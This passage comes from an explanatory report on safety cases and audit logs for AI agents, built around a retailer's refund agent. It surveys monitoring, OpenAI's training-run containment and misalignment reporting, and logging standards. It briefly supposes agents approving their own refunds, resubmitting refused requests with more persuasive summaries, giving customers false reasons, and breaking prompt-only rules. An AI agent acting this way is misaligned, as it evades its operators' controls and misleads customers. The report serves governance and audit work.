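This division suits companies that buy their models. The retailer can write the ethics and system arguments itself, but it cannot see how the supplier trained the language model, so it must get the argument about the model from the supplier or list the model's behaviour as an assumption. Habli and colleagues criticise work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, for examining dangerous capabilities apart from any particular deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sets out to rethink the foundations of safety cases for these models.

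*A Structured Approach* classifies claims, arguments and evidence, and offers four patterns for recurring problems, such as continual updates or the lack of any correct answer to test against. Whoever writes the safety case chooses the parts that fit.

| Framework | Main subject | After release | What the author must bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | An autonomous product over its whole life | Data from use feeds back into the case | The level of acceptable risk |
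| SACE | One autonomous system in its environment | Out of scope | A definition of "sufficiently safe" |
| BIG | How ethical, system and model arguments fit together | Monitoring and human oversight count as controls | The detailed arguments, for which York has separate methods |
| *A Structured Approach* | Reusable parts for any AI system | Named events trigger an update | Thresholds and a system to compare against |

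### A government tender evaluation

*A Structured Approach* applies one of its patterns to a pilot system for evaluating government tenders. Two officials normally score each supplier's bid independently and then settle any differences. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. It received the bid, the policy documents and the scoring rubric, but no past decisions to imitate, because these would have inflated its agreement with the officials.

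No tender has a provably correct score, so the claim is that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. In a trial on 200 synthetic tenders, the average inconsistency rate was 3.0% for pairs of humans and 2.8% for pairs of one human and the AI. The pilot's acceptance threshold was 5%.

The figures support a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that the new process is slightly better. If the percentages count tenders, a gap of 0.2 percentage points among 200 tenders is less than half a tender. If the two groups of results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, so the true rate for the AI pairs could be two or three points worse or better than the rate for the human pairs. The trial does make a much worse rate unlikely, but it measures consistency, and two reviewers can make the same mistake. In live use, consistency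 might even rise because reviewers give way to the AI system when they disagree with it. Habli and colleagues warn that people in some workplaces do not feel safe disagreeing with such a system.

The paper is also unclear about what has to stay below 5%. In one place, Δ is the difference between the two processes, which is −0.2 points. In another, it is the rate for the AI pairs, which is 2.8%. The pilot passes under both definitions, but a later version with a rate of 7% would pass under the first, because it is only 4 points worse than the humans, and fail under the second. A threshold can't settle a dispute unless the author defines the quantity it applies to. Rule A has fewer of these difficulties, since the retailer can check whether an approval came before a payment without comparing its agent with anything.

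### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply the idea of a safety case to a system still in training. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the safety argument has to cover training that steers the model away from unwanted behaviour, containment of the model in an isolated environment, and live monitoring. The training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.

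Several of the demands concern who reviews the argument and who is accountable for it. A member of another team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that the executives in charge of a run are accountable for both its safety case and the response to any incident, and that this counts in their performance reviews. At the retailer, the head of customer operations could then get a worse performance review if the claim about Rule A turned out to be false.

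The demands about records come closest to the question of whether a system was governed as intended:

- The company keeps tamper-proof records of all agent interactions in reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal use, so that investigators can trace what happened.
- Auditors get enough access to check that the safety argument is valid.
- Staff can trace every later use of a misaligned model (one that behaves in ways its developers did not intend), for example to generate training data or to score other models.

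The last of these has no close equivalent in the refund example, but it matters a great deal in training. A faulty model that scored another model's answers may have passed on its faults, and deleting it would not remove them from the other model.

Other requirements cover how the company investigates serious incidents. Researchers look for the root cause by experimenting on the training process. In an ablation, they remove one ingredient to see whether the behaviour disappears, and in resampling, they generate new outputs to see how often it returns. During the investigation, the company posts regular updates internally, and employees can apply to see the original interaction records. The company tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes its findings and remedies afterwards. If anyone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw,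 the company must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

OpenAI had taken a step towards such disclosure two weeks earlier, on 16 September 2026, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework and the training guidelines are both rules OpenAI set for itself. When it published the guidelines, OpenAI was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them, so they are evidence of what the company considers good practice but not yet of what it does.

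### The governance branch for the refund agent

The retailer's full safety case would contain all ten elements. The claim that the rules governed the agent is one branch of it, beside the branch that justifies the rules themselves. Its top claim is that Rules A and B governed every refund in the quarter, and six sub-claims support it:

1. **Someone with authority approved the rules, and their wording is testable.**
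   - 1.1 The manager entitled to set refund rules approved both before the quarter began.
   - 1.2 Two reviewers with the same facts would agree on whether a refund followed each rule.
2. **Every refund passed the enforcement point.**
   - 2.1 The agent had no other way to pay, including store credit.
   - 2.2 The enforcement point checked each refund against the approved version of the rules and could have stopped it.
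3. **Each decision has a record with enough detail.**
   - 3.1 For Rule A, the record gives the amount, the rule version, the approver's name, and the times of approval and payment.
   - 3.2 For Rule B, it gives the reason sent to the customer and the facts available to the agent.
4. **The log is complete and unaltered.**
   - 4.1 Every refund on the payment provider's statement has a decision record.
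   - 4.2 Nobody has changed, reordered or deleted a record since the software wrote it.
5. **The records show compliance or a handled exception.**
   - 5.1 Each of the 600 refunds above €500 has an earlier approval.
   - 5.2 In a sample of the 12,000 refunds, the reasons given to customers agree with courier and warehouse records.
   - 5.3 Staff dealt with every breach under a procedure that already existed.
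6. **The result extends to the refunds nobody checked.**
   - 6.1 Reviewers chose the sample at random from the whole quarter.
   - 6.2 The sample was large enough to support a conclusion about the rest.

The top claim needs all six, but it fails in different ways depending on which one is missing.

If sub-claim 1 fails, the other five may all be true but concern the wrong rules. Suppose an engineer raises the threshold to €5,000 without asking anyone. The enforcement point then applies the new threshold correctly, and the log shows permitted refunds between €500 and €5,000. The agent was under control, but under a rule that no manager had approved. Vague wording causes a different failure because it leaves the top claim without a definite meaning in the cases on which reviewers disagree.

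If sub-claim 2 fails, the retailer must remove the word "every" from the top claim. Refunds paid as store credit were outside the rules, even if each one was small and deserved. The retailer could restrict the top claim to card refunds, provided that it says so prominently and makes sure the board doesn't still think the claim covers everything. A failure during an outage is harder to detect. The call for the €740 refund did reach the enforcement point, which let it through without a decision, so counting the calls that arrive there would miss the problem. Sub-claim 2.2 therefore requires a check that could have stopped the payment.

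If sub-claim 3 fails, the top claim is unproved but not necessarily false. Suppose that 30 of the 600 records are marked "approved" but do not name the employee. The reviewer should mark those 30 refunds "undecidable" because the name is needed to judge them. The retailer can still report on the other 570. It should not add the missing names from memory and present the result as a record made at the time. It may find them in another original source, such as the approval system's login history, if that source is sound.

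A failure of sub-claim 4 is the most misleading, because the results under sub-claim 5 can still look perfect. If the agent paid 601 large refunds and the log lists 600, all with approvals, the retailer will calculate a compliance rate of 100%. The missing refund may also be the one that most needed checking, since the same fault can disable both the approval step and the logger. An altered record is worse than a missing one in one respect, because a missing record leaves the others usable. If someone with access to the log has moved one approval time from after a payment to before it, the reader has reason to doubt the other 599 records.

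Under sub-claim 5, the records can directly refute the top claim by showing a single large refund that was neither approved nor handled as an exception. The procedure for exceptions has to exist beforehand. Otherwise the retailer could call any breach it found at the end of the quarter an exception, and the claim could never be shown to be false.

Sub-claim 6 matters little for Rule A, because software can compare all 600 refunds with the approvals. Rule B depends on it almost entirely, because checking whether a reason is true requires looking at courier scans or asking the warehouse, and nobody will do that 12,000 times. If the reviewers sample only parcels with good tracking data, they learn nothing about the others, where the agent had less information and was probably more likely to give a false reason. The top claim then covers only the refunds they checked, or at most those with tracking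 data.

In the York notation, the retailer could instead attach an assurance claim point to the log and move sub-claim 4, the argument for the log's reliability, to a separate diagram. This would keep the main argument short, which helps in a large case. For a case that relies on a single log, it seems better to leave sub-claim 4 in the main tree, where a reader in a hurry will see it.

The retailer can plausibly support all six sub-claims for Rule A, although it still has to supply the evidence. Rule B currently fails at sub-claim 1.2. If the agent wrote "the courier lost your parcel" about a parcel that sat in a depot for three weeks and then turned up, reviewers could disagree about whether the statement was true when the agent wrote it. Until the retailer defines what counts as a true reason and which records decide it, it can claim at most that Rule A governed every refund.

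## Writing governance rules that a log can test

Managers usually start with a norm that is less definite than Rule A, such as "large refunds need human oversight". People can easily agree on this norm because it doesn't specify how large a refund must be or what counts as oversight. But reviewers cannot test it against a log. If the agent pays a €640 refund after an employee has glanced at a dashboard of the day's refunds, one reviewer could reasonably conclude that a person oversaw the payment, and another that nobody did.

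### From a norm to Rule A

To turn the norm into a rule, its author has to settle seven points. For Rule A, the retailer could settle them like this:

| Part | Rule A | Fields needed |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Paying a refund, by any route | Refund number, payment route |
| Trigger | The amount is above €500 | Amount, currency |
| Required prior event | A named employee approves this refund | Approver's name, refund number and amount on the approval |
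| Deadline | Before payment | Times of approval and payment |
| Exceptions | None in advance; the head of customer operations reviews any unapproved payment within five working days | Reviewer, decision, date |
| Evidence | Decision record, approval record, payment provider's statement | Rule version, refund number on all three |
| Owner | Head of customer operations | Name, kept with the rule |

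*AgentSpec* (2025), a language for agent rules, builds each rule from a triggering event, a set of conditions and the steps the software then takes. These parts are enough to run a rule, but its evidence and owner matter months later, when somebody has to check the rule or answer for it.

The refund number on the approval is easy to leave out, but without it an approval for one customer's €640 refund could cover another customer's. AWS's *Temporal policies*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, gives a similar rule for an agent that sells shares. The agent may sell only if someone approved a sale of the same stock and number of shares within the previous hour. As written, one approval would cover two identical sales within the hour. The rule also does not test who gave the approval, which Rule A would require.

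Rule A sets no expiry, so an approval from three weeks before payment would count. A time limit is even more important for a duty to do something later. If the head of customer operations had to review unapproved payments but had no deadline, no log could show a breach, because the review might still happen. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) gives an example based on American health privacy law, in which a records department must answer a patient's request as soon as feasible and within 30 days. A program can check the 30-day limit, but a person has to judge whether the department answered as soon as was feasible.

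The trigger can also leave a gap. An agent that refunds a €900 coat in two payments of €450 never reaches the €500 threshold. The retailer could close this gap by limiting the running total per order, but then it has to decide which events to add up. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent that requests three transfers of $2,000 at once, under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. The two rules differ by one word, and a tester who made the transfers one after another would get the same result from both. In AWS's system, a running total also covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so the total restarts from zero when the caller supplies a new one.

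### Rules that need judgement

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* offers a five-step method for deciding where each norm belongs. The author first extracts the objective from a standard or company policy, and then rewrites it as a list of seven items:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here *a* is whoever acts, *x* the kind of action, *r* the resource or outside effect, φ the precondition, δ the decision (such as allow, deny or escalate), ε the evidence and *o* the owner. In Rule A, the agent (*a*) makes a payment (*x*) from the retailer's account (*r*). If the amount is above €500, φ requires an earlier approval. The list has no separate element for a deadline, so whoever writes the rule has to put it in φ.

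In the third step, the author judges whether software could enforce the rule while the agent runs. The rule is a good candidate if the harm is hard to undo and must be prevented in advance, software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is definite and needs little social or ethical judgement, and the log can show the result clearly. The author then assigns the rule to one or more layers: the objective itself, the system's design, runtime checks, or later assurance such as audits. Finally, the author names the evidence and the owner.

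The paper applies the method to a purchasing agent that compares quotes and drafts orders:

| Requirement | Enforceable at runtime | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive orders | High | Restricted vendor directory, lookup before each order |
| A person approves purchases above €5,000 | High | Order held until approval |
| The agent uses only the systems it needs for procurement | High to medium | Limited credentials, authorisation of each tool |
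| Supplier ranking is fair, explainable and contestable | Low | Ranking design, periodic audit, human review |
| Every action that changes something is attributable and replayable | Medium to high | Logging at runtime, replay afterwards |

The approval requirement is Rule A with a different number. The access requirement involves a judgement about which systems the agent needs, but a person makes that judgement once, when issuing the credentials, and software applies it from then on. Nobody can judge fairness in advance in the same way. If the agent ranks a supplier third because of late deliveries, whether this is fair may depend on who caused the delays and whether newer suppliers had a chance to build a record, and somebody has to look at many rankings to find out. The company could add a testable rule that a named auditor reviews the rankings every quarter. A log could prove that the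 review took place, but not that the rankings were fair.

Nobody has yet tested the proposed method on a working deployment. Two studies give some idea of how many rules can be checked automatically. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, sorted 126 requirements for agents in customer service, cars and medical records. They judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of them (74%), nearly always with a simple check. The rest concerned tone, invented information, following a set procedure, or common sense. Rule B is in the invented information group. The 74% is probably higher than the share for rules in general, because it covers only rules that someone had already tried to make precise. Of the 80 agent test suites that Hong and colleagues reviewed, only 7 stated any verifiable rules.

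The figure is lower for legislation. Garg and colleagues examined 84 clauses on disclosing patients' information in HIPAA, the American health privacy law. They distinguished conditions that a program can decide using a log from those that need a person, such as whether a hospital believed a death was suspicious. By their estimate, a program could settle every condition in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. People would have to decide a larger share in the other 43. When a clause contains both kinds of condition, their algorithm decides what it can and returns the rest, which they call the "residual policy", for someone to settle later. Under Rule B, a program could check whether the courier had scanned a parcel as delivered, and leave a person to decide whether "lost" was a truthful description.

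Even a full log may not be enough to confirm compliance with a rule about purpose. Suppose the retailer's staff may open a customer's address only to handle a refund. The log shows a violation if an employee opens the addresses of 300 customers who have no refund pending. But if every customer had a refund pending, the employee could still have opened the addresses out of curiosity, and the log would be the same. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) concludes that proving compliance with such rules is "practically impossible".

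### When a field is missing

A structural rule is one that a machine can decide from recorded fields, so it fails as a test if the fields are absent. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, state this as a proposition. Let π be a structural rule and L the log. Let F(π) be the fields needed to decide the rule, and S(π) the steps whose records could help decide it, which for Rule A are approvals and payments. Let R(s, L) be the fields about step *s* that a reader can recover from the log. Provided that S(π) is not empty:

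If some f ∈ F(π) satisfies f ∉ R(s, L) for every s ∈ S(π), then π(L) = ⊥.

The symbol ⊥ means "undecidable", as opposed to "comply" or "violate". By definition, a log decides a rule only if the relevant records together contain every field the rule needs. So if a field the rule needs is in none of those records, the log does not decide the rule.

The argument depends mostly on the definition, but an example shows why the definition is reasonable. Suppose the retailer's log records the amount, approval time and payment time of each refund, but not the approver. It shows a €640 refund approved two minutes before payment. The duty manager may have approved it, or the agent may have approved its own request through a service account. The first would follow Rule A and the second would break it, but the log entry would be identical, so nobody could tell from the log which happened. The same is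 true of all 600 large refunds. Logging more events would not help unless they identified the approver.

The proposition is slightly too strong, however. Suppose the same log shows a €740 payment with an approval an hour afterwards and none before. That breaks Rule A whoever approved it, although the approver's name is missing from every record. Garg and colleagues use a logic that handles this case correctly, in which a condition can be true, false or unknown. "The approval came first, and a named employee gave it" is false if either half is false, even if the other is unknown. For a large refund, then, a missing name always prevents a finding of compliance, but not always one of violation.

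An enforcement point must treat missing information differently from an auditor, because it has to either release the payment or hold it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write rules in Datalog, a logic-based query language that treats any fact it cannot find or derive as false. One of their rules denies a protected call unless the facts include an approval. This is a sensible default for Rule A, since the worst result is usually that a customer waits. However, a rule that denied a payment only if the agent itself was the approver would let the payment through when the approver was unknown. An auditor who assumed there was no valid approval whenever the approver's name was missing could report breaches that never happened.

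The retailer has to choose which fields to log before the quarter begins. Nian and colleagues note that no later analysis can recover a field that left no trace in the surviving record.

### Which version was intended

"Governed as intended" could refer to what the managers meant, what they wrote and approved, or what the engineers loaded into the enforcement point, and these can all differ.

Even a short rule can change when it is turned into code. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds "are limited to $500 or less", followed by code that permits refunds only when the amount is less than 500. The written rule allows a refund of exactly $500, but the code refuses it. A companion page from AWS states a similar limit as "less than $500", which matches the code.

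Language models can now do much of this translation. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026), a model put 714 policy sentences into a fixed template, and ordinary software built the rules from it. The result was faithful to the original sentence in 95.7% of cases and wrong in the other 31. To find the errors, the team turned each rule back into English and had a model compare it with the original sentence. Together with a few simple checks, this sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person and caught 26 of the 31 errors. Checking only that rules are well formed works much worse. In the team's earlier system, such tests caught 9.2% of deliberately planted errors. Each rule also keeps the identifier of its source sentence, so a reviewer can trace the rule to that sentence.

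The enforcement software's language could not express conditions such as "after registration closes", so the standard export of the translated rules kept them only as comments, which the software ignores. A stricter export left out every permission that depended on a condition, so the software denied requests that needed those permissions.

Access rules are fairly easy to translate into formal rules because most have a similar form. For open-ended tasks, a survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), found no study in which models made fewer than 10% errors of meaning in the translation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that nobody can directly check whether the text and the code agree in every situation, because the text is ambiguous. With only two rules, the retailer can at least test the awkward cases by hand. Before loading Rule A, the managers could write down what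 should happen to refunds of €499.99, €500.00 and €500.01, and to a refund in pounds, and an engineer could then run all four.

The safety case should compare the agent's actions with the written version of the rule that someone with authority approved, and record the date and time that version took effect. Suppose that in a later quarter the managers lower the threshold to €400, effective 9:00 on Monday, but an engineer doesn't load the change until Wednesday. An unapproved refund of €450 on Tuesday breaks the rule, even though the enforcement point worked as configured. Without the effective date, the retailer could apply whichever threshold gave the better result. When someone adds or updates a rule that depends on earlier events, AWS's system ends every open session so that it never applies new rules to a history recorded under the old ones.

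The right response is harder to determine when the software follows the written policy but the managers meant something else. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon et al., 2026) defines a policy gap as the set of situations and actions on which the written policy and the required one differ. In one of its retail examples, the policy lets customers exchange an item only for a different option of the same product, so an agent that follows it refuses a customer who wants to exchange a broken chair for an identical one. The paper calls such behaviour "compliant but wrong".

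By the definition used in the safety case, that agent was governed as intended, even though nobody intended to refuse the chair. The definition relies on a dated text because reviewers can't inspect what managers had in mind last January, the managers may have disagreed with one another, and after a bad result they may be tempted to remember having meant something else. This makes the claim weaker than an ordinary reader might expect. The refusal still counts against the retailer in the branch of the safety case that justifies the rules, and the remedy is a corrected version of the rules that applies from its own date.

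In PolicyBank, the agent instead refines its reading of the policy using a developer's corrections during testing. This closed up to 82% of the gap between the agent and one with human guidance. The method helps find bad rules, but an agent that acts on its refined reading is following a version of the policy that nobody has approved. The retailer would need to turn each refinement into a dated rule and have a manager sign it.

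### Whether testable rules miss what matters

A critic could object that this approach favours whatever is easy to record. Customers care whether the agent is fair and truthful, and few care about approval times. If only testable rules enter the safety case, the retailer could report perfect governance of an agent that is consistently meaner to customers who write poor English.

A testable rule can also replace the norm it came from. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* warns that translation may narrow a broad requirement into "a misleading heuristic". Hong and colleagues give an example, which they present as a trade-off, of an airline's agent that must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could enforce a stricter rule that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is testable, but it would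 deny compensation to a passenger who writes "I want something for the night I spent at the airport".

The objection is a good reason to keep the original norm in the written policy, next to the rules derived from it, so that reviewers can see what the translation left out. It is a weaker reason to avoid testable rules, because a vague norm doesn't protect customers much either. The retailer can defend almost any conduct under it. Precise rules can also be enforced. In tests by Hong and colleagues, agents that had the enforceable rules only in their prompts broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks, and checks in code eliminated a large class of these violations without reducing the number of tasks the agents completed.

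Under this compromise, an agent could comply with Rule B and still mislead a customer. The retailer could redefine a true reason as one that agrees with the courier and warehouse records at the time of sending. It could add that "lost" means the courier has declared the parcel lost or has not scanned it for 14 days. The parcel that sat in a depot for three weeks would then count as lost after 14 days without a scan, and reviewers would agree that the agent could say so. But the parcel was not lost, so the customer received a false explanation. To catch this, people would still have to read a sample of the messages and judge whether they were misleading, and the retailer would have to report that result separately from compliance with the narrower rule. This review is also the part most likely to be cut when budgets are tight, because it takes staff time every quarter.

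## What each logged decision must record

For Rule A, the retailer has a list of fields that a decision record must contain. Several components fill in those fields at different times. Following one refund from request to payment shows which component supplies each field.

### A €620 refund

A customer returns a €620 camera and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order and finds that the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel. At 14:02:10 on 3 March, it proposes a call to the payment tool to refund €620 on order 5518 to the original card. The enforcement point gives the request a number, R-20417, and sends a description of it to the decision service. The service applies version 3 of Rule A and responds that the refund needs approval, so the enforcement point holds the call and alerts the refunds team.

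Maria Keller, who works on that team, checks the warehouse scan and approves the refund at 14:19:40. The enforcement point confirms that the refund number and amount on the approval match the held call, has the decision service check the rules again, and releases the call. Two seconds later the payment provider accepts the payment and returns its own reference number. The agent then tells the customer that the camera has arrived.

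The resulting decision record has twelve fields:

| Field | Entry | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Refund number | R-20417 | Which action is this? |
| Agent | Refund agent, with its model, prompt and tool versions | What acted? |
| Authority | Refund role, granted by the head of customer operations | On whose behalf, and within what limits? |
| Proposed call | Refund €620, order 5518, original card | What exactly did the agent ask to do? |
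| Facts at the time | Order paid in full; warehouse scan at 11:40; no earlier refund | What did the decision rest on? |
| Rule | Rule A, version 3 | Which rule applied? |
| Verdict | Approval required, 14:02:11; mode "enforce" | What did the rule require, and could the software have stopped the call? |
| Approval | Maria Keller, R-20417, €620, 14:19:40 | Who agreed, to what, and when? |
| Outcome | Released, 14:19:41 | What did the enforcement point do? |
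| Outside reference | Payment P-88102, 14:19:43 | Did the money move? |
| Message | "We have received your camera" | What did the agent tell the customer? |
| Links | Case number, trace number | Where are the related records? |

Each record needs separate fields for the verdict and the outcome because they can differ. In the system that *No Decision Without a Record* examines, a forbidden call in "observe" mode still goes ahead, so its record shows the decision "deny" and the effective decision "allow". With only one of those entries, a reader would miss either that the call was forbidden or that it went ahead. If the data a rule needs is unavailable and the system decides without it, the record lists the rule as "not evaluated" rather than passed.

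The outside reference is also necessary because a recorded decision does not prove that the action took place. In the same study, 155,946 requests were sent to the decision service during deliberately caused faults such as database crashes. The service recorded 287 decisions that never reached the software that requested them. Another 4,548 arrived after a two-second deadline, by which time an agent set to fail closed would have refused the call. A retailer using "allowed" entries to count refunds after such an outage could therefore count some it never paid.

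The record of the proposed call must include the details that determine the call's effect. Zhao points out that a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force lists seven minimum fields for an agent's audit record, including the action requested but not its arguments. A record with only those fields could state that the agent requested a refund but omit the €620, so nobody could tell whether Rule A applied.

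The record should name the source of each fact. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues against using "verified" without saying who verified the fact, on what evidence, and how independent they were of whoever acted. In the camera example, the record should show whether the enforcement point read the scan in the warehouse system or relied on the agent's summary.

The approval field should likewise point to an entry in the approval system, which the agent cannot write to. It should also establish that the approver had the authority to approve. In the payout example in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, a junior underwriter has access to the system but no authority to make that payout. Rule A accepts any named employee, but if the retailer later gave each employee a personal limit, the record would have to include Keller's limit.

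Even a perfect approval entry doesn't show whether the approver looked at anything. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes a signed approval record as "evidence of a recorded approval", which protects against someone later denying or altering it. For better evidence of the review, the retailer could record its steps. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) includes a demonstration record in which a reviewer rejects the leading explanation for a machine fault, adds a finding with a reference to the evidence, and authorises a different explanation, giving a reason each time. If Keller's approval included "checked warehouse scan", an auditor could look for a matching visit in the warehouse system's own access log.

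### The same refund in a debugging trace

Developers already collect traces of what their agents do. An ordinary trace of the camera refund might contain these lines:

- 14:02:06: model call, 3,412 tokens in, 188 out, 2.9 seconds
- 14:02:09: order lookup, success, 120 milliseconds
- 14:02:10: refund call, pending
- 14:19:43: refund call, success
- 14:19:46: message call, success

This is useful to an engineer who wants to know why the refund took seventeen and a half minutes. With fuller settings, the trace would also include the prompt and the €620, but not the rule version, the mode of the enforcement point or Keller's name. An auditor could not tell whether the call had waited for an employee or for a payment service that was down.

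Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, distinguishes log entries from audit records by their intended reader. A log entry helps a developer during an incident and contains what a programmer chose to write at that point in the code. An audit record has the same fields every time, because an auditor may have to reconstruct the event long afterwards with little other evidence. The retailer still needs both, since the log may contain failed attempts and error messages that explain an odd audit record.

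*Brain API* (2026) compares its system's decision records with the log of an ordinary admission controller, a checker that accepts or rejects one proposed object at a time. A reader could answer all six of an auditor's questions from the decision record alone, but only two from the log alone. The choice of questions favours the new system, because two of them concern rejected alternatives, which an admission controller never receives. A third question, whether a reader can rederive and check the decision, matters just as much for Rule A.

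### What the main proposals have in common

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor wants to reach and work back to what the records must support. Their five dimensions of auditability each have two measures:

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; average share of the needed fields for those that do |
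| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases observed; total length of the phases not observed |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the action complied? | Share of rules that the record can decide; time from a violation to its detection |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered |
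| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Level of protection, from none to digitally signed; time needed to verify it |

The paired measures detect different faults. A log may contain every refund but omit the amounts, or record only half the refunds but in full detail. Similarly, a log that covers 90% of the phases could be missing a phase with one step or a phase with a thousand.

High scores can coexist with a useless record, however. Suppose the retailer's log has an entry for each of the 600 large refunds, with every field except the approval. Counting each refund as one action and Rule A as the only structural rule, the scores are:

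- actions recorded: 600 / 600 = 100%
- fields recovered: 11 / 12 ≈ 92%
- rules decidable: 0 / 1 = 0%

Nian and colleagues call a system auditable when its measures reach thresholds chosen for the deployment, but they don't say where to set them. The retailer should require every field that Rule A depends on and worry less about the others, rather than set a threshold for the average across all fields.

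Lifecycle coverage is easy to neglect because the final action may look normal. Suppose another employee had refused the camera refund at 14:05, and Keller had approved it after the agent resubmitted the request with a more persuasive summary. A record that began with the second request would show a refund that followed Rule A. Without a record of the refusal, a reviewer would have no reason to ask why Keller agreed.

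Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, propose a "minimum action-evidence bundle" of seven elements, which they derived from a review of 24 sources:

- the acting identity and the limits of its authority;
- the policy version and the decision;
- a reference to the state of affairs before the action;
- the proposed action with its exact parameters;
- the result of any approval, change or exception;
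- a reference number from the outside system;
- a link to the trace, with optional proof that the safeguard ran.

The bundle applies to actions that change something outside the agent. The retailer would need one for each of the 12,000 refunds and each message to a customer, but not for every order lookup. Koch and Wellbrock describe a purchasing agent that correctly waits for approval, but saves the approval token without tying it to a person or to the state of the budget at the time. The purchase may have been sensible, but nobody can establish who approved it or on what facts. Koch and Wellbrock have not tested the bundle on a working system.

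Tallam's architecture has one component that decides and four existing layers (network, identity, endpoint and data) that carry out the decision. For an action *a*, the evidence record is

e(a) = ⟨Π, D(a), C, R, χ, μ⟩

Here Π is the full chain of people and agents through which the authority passed, D(a) the decision, C the policy clauses behind it, R each layer's report of whether it did its part, χ the identifiers that link related records, and μ the cryptographic protection. The decision can be more than a yes or no. In Tallam's example, an agent fetches a quarterly report, and the system replaces personal details with tokens and removes the agent's right to write to external folders for the rest of the session. The record includes both changes. If it contained only "allowed", a reader would think the agent had seen the original report.

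| What a reader needs | Nian and colleagues | Koch and Wellbrock | Tallam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted, and for whom | Responsibility attribution | Identity and limits of authority | Full delegation chain |
| What the agent asked for and what the system decided | Action recoverability | Exact parameters, decision | Decision and instructions to each layer |
| Which rule applied | Policy checkability | Policy version | Policy clauses |
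| The situation at the time | Lifecycle coverage | State before the action | No separate part |
| What happened afterwards | Action recoverability | Outcome and outside reference | Report from each layer |
| Whether the record is sound | Evidence integrity | Trace link, optional proof | Links and cryptographic protection |

They all require each logged decision to record identity, authority, the action, the rule and the outcome. A log with only these fields would already be much better evidence than a debugging trace.

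Tallam's six-part record has no place for the state of the session, although the decision procedure takes it as an input. Tallam states that anyone can reproduce a decision from the recorded chain, action and policy clauses, but some decisions also depend on what happened earlier. If the retailer limited total refunds per order, a reader would need the earlier total to reproduce a decision. Koch and Wellbrock's bundle handles this better, and the "facts at the time" field in the refund record serves the same purpose.

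### Mistaking a record for sufficient evidence

A company with a large log may be tempted to treat the existence of a record as proof that the record is adequate. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, tested how this shortcut performs on 64 invented cases. Each case concerns one decision by an agent, documented in one of eight kinds of record:

- a record of the agent's reasoning;
- a trace of messages and actions;
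- a chain from intention to execution;
- signed evidence of delegation;
- a graph of where data and results came from;
- a ledger covering a model's life from selection to monitoring;
- a firewall's log of tool calls;
- a record of permissions that supports replay.

Solozobov generated each kind of record under eight conditions. In one, nothing is missing. Three others respectively remove the evidence of delegation and approval, the policy, and context such as the model version. Another introduces contradictory identities, and another breaks links between records that still look valid. Of the remaining two, one keeps only the final action, and the other keeps only documents written afterwards, such as a compliance report.

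A case counts as sufficient only if the record establishes every property that the question about it requires. The eight properties are who acted, on whose authority, what the agent requested and did, under which policy, on what basis, with which data or resources, in which version of the system, and how strongly the evidence is verified. Only the 8 complete cases pass. The simple methods accepted many more:

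| Test for sufficiency | Cases accepted | Wrongly accepted | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A record fits its schema | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A ledger entry exists | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| Four standard types of document exist | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| A validator for that kind of record passes | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Software scores each property | 8 | 0 | 0% |

When the evidence of delegation and approval was missing, the first three methods accepted all eight cases. This gap would matter most for Rule A.

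The property-level scorer never overclaimed, but it scored only 288 of 512 properties correctly (56.25%). It did well on which data or resources the agent had touched (56 of 64) and badly on what action the agent had requested, been allowed or carried out (16 of 64). It detected that a case fell short but often misidentified which properties were deficient. It was no better than the document checklist or the validators for accepting or rejecting a case.

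These figures do not measure how often real companies overclaim. One person designed the cases, the properties and the scorer, and rules generated the correct answers. Two runs of those rules agreed perfectly, which shows only that the rules are repeatable. The three weakest methods were deliberately simple, so beating them is not much of an achievement.

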